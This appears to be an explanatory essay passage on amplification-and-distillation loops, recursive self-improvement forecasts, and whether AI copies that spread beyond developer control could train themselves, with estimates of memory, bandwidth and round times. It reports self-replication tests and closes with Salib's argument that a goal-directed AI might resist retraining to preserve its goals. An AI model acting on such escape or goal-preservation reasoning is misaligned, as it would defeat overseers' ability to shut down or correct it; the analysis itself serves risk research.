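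Larger samples slow this down. Real language models also generalise from their training data, so they rarely lose a method as completely as in this calculation. Song and colleagues cite earlier work in which models got worse by training on their own output, and a 2024 study by Gillman and colleagues in which a reliable checker prevented this. Their own test with true answers supports that finding, because coverage stopped falling once no wrong answers could enter the training data.

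A checker can remove wrong answers, but it doesn't prevent the accidental loss of one correct method among several. Coverage wouldn't reveal this loss as long as another method still solved the same problems. The loss could matter later, on a problem that only the missing method can solve.

Fresh data can bring lost methods back. If 10 of the 100 solutions in each generation came from the original source, a lost method that appears there 1% of the time would return after about ten generations on average. Developers can also keep the data from earlier rounds, as OpenAI did with its theorem prover. He and colleagues describe another approach, which uses ordinary text as the checker. The model reasons about what comes next in a document and earns a reward if it predicts the actual words. Because people wrote the text, the model can learn things from it that none of the copies could have supplied.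 He and colleagues expect such rewards to keep working as models improve, because they depend on the supply of text, not on the model's own judgement.

### Problems that models write for themselves

A loop also needs problems of the right difficulty. In some systems, a model writes its own problems, and He and colleagues compare several of these systems. In Absolute Zero, a model invents programming tasks, a computer runs the code to find the correct result, and the model then tries to solve the tasks. This method needs no problems or solutions written by people.

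R-Zero uses two models, a proposer that writes questions and a solver that answers them. The proposer gets the highest reward when the solver is about 50% confident, and the solver trains on its own majority-vote answers. A 50% target makes sense because methods such as DeepSeek's GRPO need a mix of right and wrong answers, and the mix is most even when the solver succeeds half the time.

But the solver's confidence can differ from its success rate. If half of its answers agree, they may share a mistake, or the question may be unclear. R-Zero therefore steers training towards questions on which the solver's answers disagree, and votes are least trustworthy on hard questions. Absolute Zero avoids this problem by running programs to get its answers. He and colleagues argue that such checks stay equally reliable however capable the model becomes, and consider these checks the more promising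 basis for long training.

Running a program shows what it does, but not whether the task was worth learning. A proposer could fill the training data with complicated programs that nobody needs, just as models that invent theorems drift towards unimportant ones. Self-written problems can provide unlimited practice in subjects where a computer can work out the answer, but they can't teach the solver new facts about the world, because the proposer has the same gaps in its knowledge.

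### A loop with a stopping rule

*LoOPSD* (Fan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop that checks before each round whether there is still anything to gain. A language model processes each token through a series of layers. *LoOPSD* amplifies the model by running some consecutive layers twice with the same weights, which takes more computation and sometimes gives better answers.

Each round has these steps:

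1. Try every block of consecutive layers on questions with known answers, and keep the best few.
2. Compare these few with the ordinary model on 100 other questions.
3. If none of them beats the ordinary model, stop.
4. Otherwise, use the best one as the teacher. The student writes answers with its layers in the normal order, and on-policy distillation moves its probabilities towards the teacher's.
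5. Start again with the improved student, for at most ten rounds.

Step 3 is a practical test for Christiano's fixed point, where amplification no longer improves on the model. In one experiment, a Qwen model with four billion weights, limited to 128 tokens of reasoning per GSM8K problem, rose from 33.8% accuracy after the first round to 50.9% after the sixth. A model trained the same way but without repeated layers reached 26.4%. In other tests with a smaller model, the final student outperformed the first teacher at all six limits on reasoning length, so the later rounds had added something that copying the first teacher could not.

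The known answers affect the student only through the choice of which layers to repeat. A model with 30 layers has 465 possible blocks of consecutive layers, so that choice carries less than nine bits of information per round, far too little to describe the solutions to thousands of problems. Nearly everything else the student learned must have been implicit in its starting weights. This supports the reply to the objection about shared knowledge.

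The student may have learned mostly to be brief. With a limit of 400 tokens, a Qwen model with 1.7 billion weights improved from 42.3% to 78.1% in one round and to 79.6% by the end. Another method, which used no repeated layers and simply told the teacher to reason concisely, reached 76.7%. Much of the gain under such tight limits probably comes from finishing within them, and these scores don't show how much would remain without a limit.

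The stopping rule is also imprecise. Another round starts if a block of layers gets just one more question right out of 100, but for a model that is right 90% of the time, chance typically moves the score by about three questions. Some runs went on too long. On one set of word problems, the four-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 90.3% after the first round to 88.7% at the end. A larger validation set would catch such declines more often, but would need more questions with known answers.

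## Whether the loop amounts to recursive self-improvement

By the definition given earlier, AlphaGo Zero already improved itself recursively, because each gain in the network strengthened the search that trained the next network. People who worry about recursive self-improvement usually mean a faster process, in which every gain makes the next one larger or quicker. Extra copies can shorten the rounds a good deal and make each round's gain slightly larger, but they don't produce that process by themselves. For the gains to keep growing, the loop itself has to improve, for example through a better checker or training method, and copies can supply that only by doing AI research.

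### Shrinking, steady and growing gains

Suppose the first round adds 10 points to a model's score and each later round adds 0.6 times as much as the one before. The second round adds 6 points, the third 3.6 and the fourth about 2.2. The total approaches 10/(1 − 0.6) = 25 points, and the model has gained about 23 of them after five rounds. In general, if the first gain is g and the ratio between successive gains is r, the total stays below g/(1 − r) as long as r is less than 1. Growth is steady if r is exactly 1 and accelerates if r is greater than 1.

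| Ratio | Total after 3 rounds | After 10 rounds | After 50 rounds | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 19.6 | 24.8 | 25.0 | 25 |
| 0.9 | 27.1 | 65.1 | 99.5 | 100 |
| 1.0 | 30.0 | 100 | 500 | None |
| 1.1 | 33.1 | 159 | about 11,600 | None |

The points need to be on a scale with no maximum, such as Elo, because scores on a test marked out of 100 would flatten out even if the loop were accelerating. We can tell very little from early rounds about where a loop is heading. Suppose two loops each gain 10 points in the first round, and each later gain is 0.9 times the previous one in the first loop and 1.1 times in the second. After three rounds they are only six points apart, although the first loop's total gain will level off at 100 points while the second's will keep growing.

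No real loop keeps the same ratio forever. If the checker, the supply of problems and the training method all stay the same, the loop approaches Christiano's fixed point, where amplification no longer beats the model, so the ratio must eventually fall below 1. Language models that judged their own answers reached that point within a few rounds. The ratio can stay high for longer if someone improves those parts, for example by writing harder problems when the old ones become too easy. So far, human researchers have made most of these improvements.

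### What more copies change

The clearest effect of more copies is that each round takes less time. Suppose a round takes nine days of generating answers and one day of training. With ten times as many machines generating answers, the round takes 1.9 days, and however many machines are added, it still takes at least the one day of training. At 1.9 days each, five rounds take under ten days instead of fifty. If each round gains 0.6 times as much as the one before, the model gets its 23 points in that shorter time, but the limit is still 25.

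Copies can also make more attempts at each question, which raises the gain per round, though slowly, as the earlier figures for best-of-n suggested. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026), a study of how agents use extra computing, measures the increase in Elo and notes that independent sampling gains exactly 400 points for every tenfold increase in computing. If a perfect judge compares the best of ten outputs with a single output from the same model, the ten win ten times out of eleven, because the best of all eleven is equally likely to be any of them. Odds of ten to one correspond to a lead of 400 Elo points, whatever the quality of the model.

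A student that reproduced best-of-10 perfectly would gain another 400 points in each of the next two rounds. On this scale, a loop with a perfect judge and perfect distillation has a ratio of 1 until the model runs out of better outputs to find. Real loops do worse because training loses part of each gain, the judge misses some errors and the attempts become less varied. Running ten times as many copies would not fix most of these problems. If the extra attempts raised every gain in the first example by a fifth, the limit would rise from 25 points to 30.

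Running more copies of a model multiplies the work done. In an example from the research group Epoch AI, doubling the number of copies doubles the output but doesn't improve any single answer.

Running more copies doesn't shorten every delay. In a July 2026 interview with the podcaster Rob Wiblin, Ord compared a newly trained superintelligent system to a brilliant graduate who has never held a job. Copies could pool what they learn at work, but they can't experience events that haven't happened yet. Ord estimated that such a system would need between six months and twenty years before it could perform at a senior level, depending on the job.

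More copies therefore do make the gains larger or faster, but mostly faster, and this is no reason to expect growth without limit.

### The exchange rate between inference and training

Amplification uses compute to run a model, whereas much of the progress in AI has come from using compute to train models. The rate at which compute for running a model can replace compute for training indicates how much a round of the loop could improve the model.

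Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured the trade-off between training and search in Hex. For each tenfold increase in training, a program could reach the same Elo rating with about a fifteenth of the search, until it was hardly searching at all. Equivalently, ten times as much search raised the rating by the same amount as about seven times as much training.

In a 2023 review of several techniques, Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson estimated that using 10 to 100 times as much compute for inference could cut the compute needed for training by about a factor of 10. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* records their warning that the figure varies widely between techniques and subjects.

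*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives a newer estimate. A model trained with 10²⁴ operations needed 1.6 million tokens of inference to score 70% on the GPQA-diamond science questions. A model trained with ten times as many operations needed 111,300, about a fourteenth as many. The paper gives the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, but these token counts work out at about 1.2. The token counts also don't reflect that the larger model uses more computation per token. If developers scale weights and data equally, as Ord describes, ten times the training computation means about three times the weights, and the saving in inference computation would be closer to a factor of five.

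In the Forethought essay, Ord uses the rule of thumb that an order of magnitude more inference is worth 0.7 orders of magnitude more pretraining. By that rule, a thousandfold amplification is worth about 125 times as much pretraining. If distillation kept the whole gain, one round would improve the model as much as that increase in pretraining would.

The rule can't hold indefinitely, though. Epoch AI notes that the trade works only within a limited span, often a few orders of magnitude. Ord similarly notes that many techniques stop improving at some level of inference, and that going further has required substantial work by scientists and engineers. That work was already succeeding when Ord wrote, since OpenAI had shown its o3 model making use of 10,000 times as much computing as the company's smallest reasoning model.

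### Ord's case and his doubts

Ord argues that if the loop works for language models, it could improve them a lot before the gains stop. Each round might be much shorter than the gap between major pretraining runs. Earlier systems that improved themselves were confined to a narrow subject such as Go, or improved only one ability and were limited by the others. A language model in the loop could plausibly improve its general intelligence.

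Ord's main evidence is AlphaGo Zero, which surpassed AlphaGo Lee after 36 hours of training, although AlphaGo Lee had trained for months. He calls this a proof of concept, in which a small team rapidly went far beyond the best existing system. But he says it isn't at all clear whether the same thing would work for language models. The loop might level off quickly, need a much larger model after every round, or take too many rounds. Overcoming the obstacles might also take years of engineering.

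AlphaGo Zero supports these doubts as well as the hopes. It levelled off after 40 days, when the network could no longer meaningfully improve at predicting the search. The search was still far stronger than the network alone, so amplification still had something to add, and progress stopped because distillation failed. It isn't obvious that playing more games the same way would have fixed this. Part of AlphaGo Zero's advantage over AlphaGo Lee also came from a better method, which people had designed.

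A later version of the essay, *Inference Scaling and AI Governance Technical Report*, softens several claims about deployment but keeps the claim that the loop could be a form of recursive self-improvement. By July 2026, Ord thought that recursive self-improvement probably wouldn't cause an intelligence explosion, though he still found one credible. He told Wiblin that much depends on the kind of work AI progress requires. If it only requires making small changes to existing methods and keeping whatever helps, current models might manage it and growth could be explosive. But progress may need rare ideas such as connectionism (building intelligence from networks of simple units), which models haven't yet shown they can produce.

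### When AI does the research

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses a test from economics for whether AI progress can accelerate without more outside inputs, such as human researchers. Let A be the quality of AI algorithms and Ȧ the speed at which it improves. Progress is self-sustaining if the growth rate Ȧ/A rises with A while outside inputs are held constant. This happens when the elasticity of Ȧ with respect to A is above 1, meaning that a 1% rise in A raises Ȧ by more than 1%.

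If the elasticity is 0.5, doubling A makes discovery 1.41 times as fast. But the next doubling requires twice as much improvement, so it takes 1.41 times as long as the last. At an elasticity of 1, every doubling takes the same time. At 1.2, each doubling takes 13% less time than the one before. This is the earlier ratio model, with rounds of equal length and gains measured as percentage growth.

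There is little historical evidence for an elasticity above 1. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates well below 1 in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, where steady progress has needed more and more research. Studies of software and AI algorithms, including one by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson in 2025, also estimate the elasticity at below 1 unless another feedback loop helps.

AI that does research would create a feedback loop, because better algorithms would provide more and better AI researchers, who would improve the algorithms further. Eth and Davidson examined whether this could cause a software intelligence explosion, in which capabilities advance rapidly even with a fixed stock of chips, and they treated it as a serious possibility. Copies matter much more here than in the fixed loop, because they do the work that people used to do.

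Even so, the slowest part of research limits how much the whole can speed up. Suppose half the work becomes ten times faster and the other half stays the same. The whole then takes 55% as long, a speed-up of about 1.8 times. Making the first half infinitely fast would only raise that to 2. Experiments are an obvious candidate for the slow half, since a million copies with good ideas would still have to share the same chips to test their ideas.

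### *AI 2027* and the forecasts

*AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's April 2025 scenario, combines a distillation loop with automated research. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?* summarises the plot: AI research becomes fully automated in 2027, which leads to a powerful cycle of self-improvement. In March 2027, a fictional company makes two breakthroughs with the help of thousands of AI researchers, and one of them is iterated distillation and amplification. The company gets it to work on mathematics and code, and also on tasks where quality is hard to verify. It then runs 200,000 copies of the resulting model, but because of bottlenecks its algorithmic progress becomes only about four times as fast.

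In the scenario, AIs do research first, and the loop is one of the results. Copying alone doesn't set off the explosion. Part of the breakthrough existed before the scenario was published, since DeepSeek-R1 and similar models had already learned from their own checked answers. The harder part, reliable gains on tasks without a good checker, remains doubtful. Published loops in which models judge themselves have mostly stalled, though companies may have better unpublished methods. As of December 2026, the scenario's date for full automation has not yet arrived.

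Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, still thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI companies will fully automate their research in 2027. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) records a discussion between him and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind. Erdil gave a 10–20% chance that, within three years, better software alone would set off a feedback loop lasting many orders of magnitude of progress, while Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. Ord defines transformative AI as AI that could take over the world and at least double the pace of science. His median date for it is 2038, though he can't rule out its arrival in nine months.

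Christiano's forecast is closer to Kokotajlo's. In Patel's November 2026 interview, *Paul Christiano*, he gave a one-in-three chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government will arrive within a year if nothing slows development. These forecasts differ mostly over how soon AI can take over the remaining parts of research and how far software can improve with a fixed stock of chips.

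### How much research AI already does

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Before June, the agents' total running time had been less than the time people worked. OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an automated research intern, which can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

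The company's November update, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, examines the agents' uneven performance. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference systems.

Three workdays of agent time don't amount to three extra researchers, because over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed a person to intervene at least once, and high-level planning made up only a tiny share of what the agents wrote. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' effort and become the main bottlenecks. It thinks computing may also limit progress more as other bottlenecks ease, and that research as a whole will probably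 speed up less than these measures do. The figures show that AI is helping to improve the loop, but they don't show that this help is making progress self-sustaining.

A more direct test measures how well a model chooses experiments. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave models eight open-ended problems in AI research, such as choosing data for training a language model. Each model designed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent ran the experiments on a single chip for up to 40 hours. Jaffe and Sherburn compared each model with the best attempt on each problem by any of 24 human experts, who worked with the same coding agent as the models.

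Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts' best attempts, meaning it typically reached a given result with less than half the computing time. That estimate has a wide uncertainty range, from 1.15 to 4.37, because it is based on only eight problems. A run with Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert. Among leading models, this efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every fourteen months before that.

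The quality of the final results rose much more slowly, doubling every 14.6 months with no sign of acceleration. Models have rapidly become faster at matching what experts can achieve, but they are surpassing it more gradually.

Extra thinking brought only a modest improvement. Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 keep reasoning between experiments until it had written 200,000 tokens or the current experiment had finished. Its efficiency rose by a factor of 1.38 and its cost by 53%, though the true effect on efficiency could be zero. At the recent rate of progress, newer models would bring the same gain in about six weeks.

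None of the 540 submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a component that was new to the research literature. Most adjusted a known method or combined several. This fits Ord's worry about rare ideas, but the experts' submissions contained no inventions either, so the problems may not have required any. The models showed a clearer weakness when they had to work without seeing how their results would be scored, as researchers often do. On four of the problems, the efficiency of the two models tested fell by half or more, although with so few problems this could be chance.

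*TasteVal* also gives the models their problems, whereas a research laboratory has to decide what is worth studying. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two AI safety research proposals was better. On the 92 test pairs, Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers' preferences 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for human researchers and 50% for guessing.

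More copies don't seem to solve this problem. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared over 90,000 research proposals from groups of AI agents with the papers that people in the same fields went on to publish. Even with groups up to 17 times larger, the results levelled off well below the human level. The agents were better at finding the directions a field would take than at turning them into the specific approaches that researchers pursued. The comparison measures similarity to human choices more than quality, since a proposal can be good even if nobody has followed it up. But by this measure, it is direct evidence that adding agents stops widening the range of useful ideas.

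Jaffe and Sherburn put the rapid trend in *TasteVal* into the AI Futures Project's forecasting model. The share of simulations in which improving research judgement was enough to make progress accelerate rose from 51% to 88%, and the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call these naive extrapolations because the calculation assumes that the trend continues and that skill at choosing problems improves as fast as skill at designing experiments.

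They also applied their results to the model of Cunningham and colleagues, who had estimated that AI's effect on research was too weak for self-sustaining progress. Adding the improvement in choosing experiments made the effect strong enough for most plausible values, but only if AI directed every experiment and no research money went to people. If people still received a third of the spending, progress was self-sustaining only under the more favourable half of the assumptions, and never when experiments took more than about 30% of the budget. OpenAI is still some way from full automation, since its staff set the research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

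## What copies that have spread would need to run the loop

Copying an AI system doesn't change its weights, even if it spreads to a million computers outside its developer's control. To improve through amplification and distillation, the copies would also have to train, which takes far more memory than running the model and requires many machines to combine their work. A few thousand copies would need years for a large round of the loop that a leading company could finish in hours. Millions of copies might need only days, provided their hardware could train the model at all.

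The argument's fifth premise is that copies that have spread have the means to run the loop. The table compares what is needed to run more copies with what is needed to run the loop.

| | More copies | The loop |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Access to a running model | Weights that the population can change |
| Memory per weight | Half a byte to 2 bytes | About 16 bytes for ordinary training |
| Links between machines | Enough to deliver the weights once | Enough to collect answers and combine updates |
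| Checker | None | A reliable one for each kind of task |
| After training | Nothing | Delivery of the new weights to every copy |
| Motive | A reason to spread | A reason to accept a changed successor |

### What replication tests have shown

Tests of replication cover only the middle column. RepliBench, a set of tests built by the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), includes one that measures whether an agent can start copies of itself across a network of machines, and whether each copy can do the same. When the institute published the tests in 2025, the best of five models passed more than half the tasks in 15 of 20 categories, given ten attempts at each task. The institute still concluded that none of the five posed a credible threat of replicating by itself.

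Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai reported in December 2024 that two open models could produce a working copy of themselves. Meta's model did so in 50% of trials and Alibaba's in 90%. On the benchmark *SOCK* (2025), eight leading models succeeded in 26 of 40 combinations of model and task. *SOCK* counts even copying a file on the same computer as replication, though it ranks copying to a second machine as harder and riskier.

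The results may matter for security, because an AI system that can copy and start itself unaided is harder to shut down. Critics object that copying files and starting a program is routine for software. Even a perfect score would not be evidence of self-improvement, because an agent can pass without changing any weights.

### Weights and memory

Copies of an agent can run the loop on their own model only if they have its weights. An agent is often a small program that sends requests to a model on a company's servers. The program can spread, but the weights stay with the company, and only the company can train them. Copies that run a downloaded open model would have the weights.

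Copies that have the weights would also need much more memory to run the loop, because training a model takes far more memory than running it. Running a model usually takes two bytes per weight, or half a byte if compressed. Ordinary training also requires storing which direction to change each weight, two running averages of earlier changes, and a more precise version of the weight itself, for a total of about sixteen bytes per weight. A model with 72 billion weights therefore needs 144 gigabytes to run, 36 when compressed, and over 1,150 to train.

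Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) describe in *Covenant-72B* how they trained a 72-billion-parameter model over ordinary internet connections. They expected each participant to provide at least eight Nvidia B200 chips, which together have about 1.4 terabytes of memory. A machine with one good graphics card could slowly run a compressed version of the finished model, but it couldn't have joined the training.

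Most methods for training over slow connections don't remove this obstacle. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Pretraining A Large Language Model using Distributed GPUs* that each machine still has to train the entire model. Developers can split a model across machines instead, but the machines then have to exchange intermediate results throughout the calculation. LoRA, which trains a small set of additional weights, takes far less memory, but hidden traits passed from teacher to student when this method was used.

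### Making data and updating weights

Scattered machines are well suited to the amplification half of the loop. When Anthony and colleagues trained an AI to play Hex, creating expert moves took most of the running time. The searches were independent and each sent back less than a kilobyte, so the researchers concluded that separate machines could share the work even with very low bandwidth.

Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) takes 60 megabits per second as a typical home upload speed. At that speed, one machine could upload a million Hex moves in a little over two minutes. A written answer of 10,000 tokens is about 40 kilobytes, so the same connection could upload nearly 200 per second, many more than a home computer could generate.

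Updating the weights is much harder to divide among machines. In the ordinary method, each machine calculates changes to all the weights from its share of the data, and the machines combine their changes before the next step. Epoch AI calculates that for a model like DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion weights, each exchange over home internet connections would take about eight days. Training would need about 235,000 exchanges, which would take roughly 5,000 years.

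One solution is to spread only the data generation across many machines. Prime Intellect, a company that organises training across separate computers, did this for INTELLECT-2, a reasoning model with 32 billion weights. More than 800 machines took part, and those that wrote and scored answers used four times as much computing power as those that updated the weights. The machines writing answers didn't need the latest weights, because this kind of reinforcement learning still works when the answers come from a version a few updates old.

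A population of copies could divide the loop in the same way. Most copies would only need hardware that can run the model, and a small group would do the training. If that group's machines stopped, the whole loop would stop.

### The largest training runs over the internet

The other solution is to combine updates less often and make them smaller. In DiLoCo, a method from Google DeepMind, every machine starts with the same weights and trains alone for many steps. The machines then average their changes and start again from the result. If they do this every 500 steps instead of every step, they communicate 500 times less often, and Epoch AI reports only a small loss in quality.

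But the loss grows with the number of machines. Going from one machine to eight wasted about a third of the computing. Epoch AI estimates that if this pattern continued, 10,000 machines would need six times as much computing as a single data centre to reach the same result. More copies would still help, but each would contribute less.

Lidin and colleagues combined this approach with heavy compression. Each participant trained for 30 steps and then divided its changes into blocks of 4,096. It sent only the 64 largest changes in each block, using 12 bits for the position of each change and 2 for its value. Each block therefore took 896 bits instead of 131,072, a 146-fold reduction. The participant saved the changes it left out and added them to its next update, so it eventually sent small changes that kept going in the same direction.

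The finished model was trained on 1.1 trillion tokens. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, it scored 67.1%, compared with 65.6% for Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in a data centre on 2 trillion tokens. On HellaSwag, a test of commonsense, it scored 80.6%, compared with Llama 2's 84.3%. Training on scattered machines therefore works at a useful scale, though the comparison is with a model from 2023. By the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token, the run used about 5 × 10²³ operations, roughly a thousandth of Epoch AI's estimate for the largest models of 2025.

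*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey from June, describes this as the largest known model trained on such open networks. A smaller project used hardware closer to what ordinary people own. *Agora* (2026) describes a 40-day run in which 330 contributors, most of them with consumer graphics cards, trained a model with 8.6 billion weights on 500 billion tokens. Machines could join, fail and leave during the run. In smaller experiments, training suffered only when fewer than about 85% of the machines took part in combining updates, and it recovered once the failing machines were removed.

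These projects had advantages that copies outside anyone's control might lack. Lidin and colleagues passed updates through a commercial storage service and used a public blockchain to coordinate and reward participants. A program tested whether contributions improved the model, and the system limited the effect of any single update. The contributors volunteered their machines, and the project could operate in the open.

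Companies can also use these techniques. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) presents a version from Google DeepMind for training across distant data centres. Progress in low-bandwidth training therefore helps companies with several large sites as well as people with one graphics card each.

### How long one round would take

A 2024 analysis of rogue replication by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found no decisive barrier to a population of copies growing large enough to do the work of thousands or even millions of people. Whether the loop is practical depends on where in that range the population falls.

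Suppose the model has a trillion weights, and each human-equivalent is one copy that writes ten tokens per second. Writing a token takes about two operations per weight, so each copy uses about 2 × 10¹³ operations per second. In one round, the population writes 100 million answers of 10,000 tokens each and trains on the best tenth. Training takes about six operations per weight for each token. Writing the answers takes about 2 × 10²⁴ operations, and training takes about 0.6 × 10²⁴.

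In the table below, the computing speeds of the two populations of copies follow from these assumptions, and the speeds of the network and the data centre are Epoch AI's estimates from the end of 2025.

| Who runs the round | Operations per second | Time for one round |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 copies | 2 × 10¹⁶ | 4 years |
| Largest active internet training network | 9 × 10¹⁷ | 33 days |
| 1 million copies | 2 × 10¹⁹ | 1.5 days |
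| One leading data centre | 3 × 10²⁰ | 2.4 hours |

The data centre is 15,000 times faster than the thousand copies and 15 times faster than the million. A smaller round would shorten all the times by the same factor. These estimates could be far too high or far too low. Writing text leaves much of a chip's arithmetic capacity idle, so the copies' chips might train faster than the figures imply. But training could also take longer, because the estimates assume that every copy works on the loop all the time, that every machine has enough memory, and that combining updates takes no time. If the copies spent nine-tenths of their time earning money to pay for their computers, the million copies would need 15 days and the thousand about 41 years.

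A population of millions could therefore run the loop at a meaningful speed, if METR's upper figure is achievable and the copies have suitable hardware. It would have over twenty times as much computing power as the largest internet training network. A small population would fall steadily behind its developer, which could finish thousands of rounds or release a new model before the copies finished one round.

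The gap could narrow. Epoch AI finds that the largest internet training runs have grown about twentyfold per year since 2020, compared with fivefold for leading models. If both trends continued, internet training would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts they will, because the networks would need to gather an enormous amount of hardware. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, peaked at 2.4 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, less than a hundredth of the speed of the data centre in the table.

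### Checkers and the return of new weights

The copies would also need tools for judging their answers, some of which are easy to take along. The proof checker Lean is free software, a computer can run tests on programs anywhere, and large sets of mathematics problems with known answers are public. The copies could use these to get better at proofs and programming.

Such checkers don't cover most of what copies operating on their own would need to do, such as finding customers or planning months ahead. Income could serve as a score, but it arrives slowly, depends partly on luck, and can reward dishonest work as much as useful work. If the copies judged their own answers instead, they would probably hit the same limits that earlier loops of this kind reached within two to four rounds.

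After training, the new weights have to reach the copies. A trillion weights at two bytes each make a two-terabyte file, which takes about three days to send at 60 megabits per second. Every copy that receives the file needs another machine to send it, so over home connections even a well-organised population would need about three days per round. Machines that can run such a large model usually have much faster connections, and LoRA updates are far smaller. Delivery would add little time for populations that have those connections or send only LoRA updates.

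Copies that miss an update keep the old weights and may still supply usable answers for a while. But only copies that receive the new weights get smarter, so the population would gradually split into versions with different abilities.

### Agents that ran the loop on another model

Agents can already carry out the loop when people give them the hardware. In *Athanor*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave four agents, all running Claude Opus 5.5, eight graphics chips each and 104 hours to train Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model with four billion weights and no training in following instructions. The agents had no access to Claude's weights, so they couldn't train themselves, and the rules forbade them to use any other model as a teacher.

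The agents chose the data, wrote training programs and decided what to try next without research advice from people. They raised the model's average score on six kinds of task from 15.9 to 67.3, compared with 66.5 for the version that Qwen's developers had trained to follow instructions. On a second set of tests that the agents didn't know about, their model scored 48.2 and the developers' version scored 47.9. The developers' two reasoning models scored higher on both sets.

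Late in the project, one agent planned a method that it called expert iteration in its notes. It had the current best model write four answers to each problem, used a program to find the correct ones, and kept the shortest correct answer. After the model trained on 4,840 of these answers, its score rose from 63.97 to 64.99. A second round left the score at about 64.8. The two rounds together used 86.3 chip-hours, which would cost about $300 at the rental price that Zhou and colleagues use.

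The one-point gain is about as large as the uncertainty in the scores. The model also produced too few of the examples it needed most. It often hit its token limit on large logic puzzles before reaching an answer, and the agent trained it on short answers to try to fix this. But the model rarely solved those puzzles, so it produced few correct answers to train on and even fewer short ones. The share of logic answers that hit the limit hardly changed.

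Most of the improvement came earlier. Training on public examples of reasoning took the model to about 50 points, and reinforcement learning with a checker took it to nearly 62. Stronger models had written much of the public data, so the small model was learning partly from them. Copies trying to surpass their own level might not find a stronger model to learn from.

Zhou and colleagues also supplied much that a population outside human control would have to arrange for itself. Their system ran the jobs, removed test questions from the training data and protected the tests from tampering. When the computing provider took back three of the four machines during the run, an operator moved the agents to new ones. The project cost about $11,800, of which the agents' own thinking accounted for only 9%. For this small model, chips cost far more than expertise, which is a disadvantage for a population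 with plenty of copies and little training hardware.

### Pooling what the copies learn

The best case for the fifth premise, which the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt made in 2023, is that copies could learn from everything that any of them does. Because all the copies have the same weights, an update that one copy calculates from its experience also fits the others, so they could share skills more directly than any group of people can. A million copies working for one day would collect about 2,700 years of experience, and if they combined their updates, each could benefit from all of it.

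Internet training already works this way, since the machines learn from different data and average their changes. The agents in *Athanor* also found they could combine separately trained models. One agent averaged the weights of two models that had each scored about 57, and the result scored 59.95 without further training. But averaging a strong model with weaker ones brought no gain, and improvement slowed once all the team's models had become closely related.

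Experience also has to contain something worth learning. If a million copies do similar jobs in similar ways, most of those 2,700 years of experience will be repetition. Within an hour, the four agents in *Athanor* had all chosen the same collection of reasoning examples as their main source. They later tried two alternatives, which scored lower, but they never compared the collection with another source under equal conditions. Without a checker, the copies also couldn't tell which of their experiences to imitate, and averaging would spread bad habits along with good ones.

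Sharing text is much easier than sharing weights. One agent noticed that its model often got stuck repeating itself when it always chose the most probable token, as most of the tests required. The agent changed the training so that the model wrote a quarter of its practice answers under that same rule, and used better practice problems. The score rose from 49.7 to 57.3. All four agents were using the change within six hours. Copies that have spread could exchange notes on findings like this over any connection and become more effective without training.

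### Whether an AI would accept a changed successor

Replication and retraining also carry different risks for an AI with its own goals. Salib (2024) argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* that such an AI would have good reason to avoid retraining. He uses words like "want" and "fear" as shorthand for how a system acts, without assuming that it has feelings.

People have trouble making sure that a more capable system shares their goals. Salib argues that an AI training a more capable successor has the same trouble, even if the successor starts as a copy of itself. He imagines an AI that was rewarded for making paper clips but came to value bending metal. It retrains itself with the same rewards, and the successor discovers that casting is faster and comes to value casting. The successor does better by the original score but no longer pursues what its predecessor cared about. The AI can't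 easily prevent this, because its goals lie in patterns across billions of weights that nobody yet knows how to read.

Exact copies avoid that problem because they begin with the same goals, but Salib thinks they may still come into conflict. For example, if each copy wants to bend as much metal as possible itself, every new copy competes with the others for metal. He expects such goals to be common because training usually rewards a system for what it does, not for what others do. Still, on his account an AI has a clearer reason to fear retraining than copying, so it might spread and then refuse to run the loop.

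Whether an AI refuses to improve itself depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: noticing the risk, improving itself, and keeping a successor's goals the same. Salib expects them in that order, from easiest to hardest. The AI would then understand the danger before it could retrain itself, and would wait until it could preserve its goals. If it could retrain itself first, it might go through several rounds before stopping.

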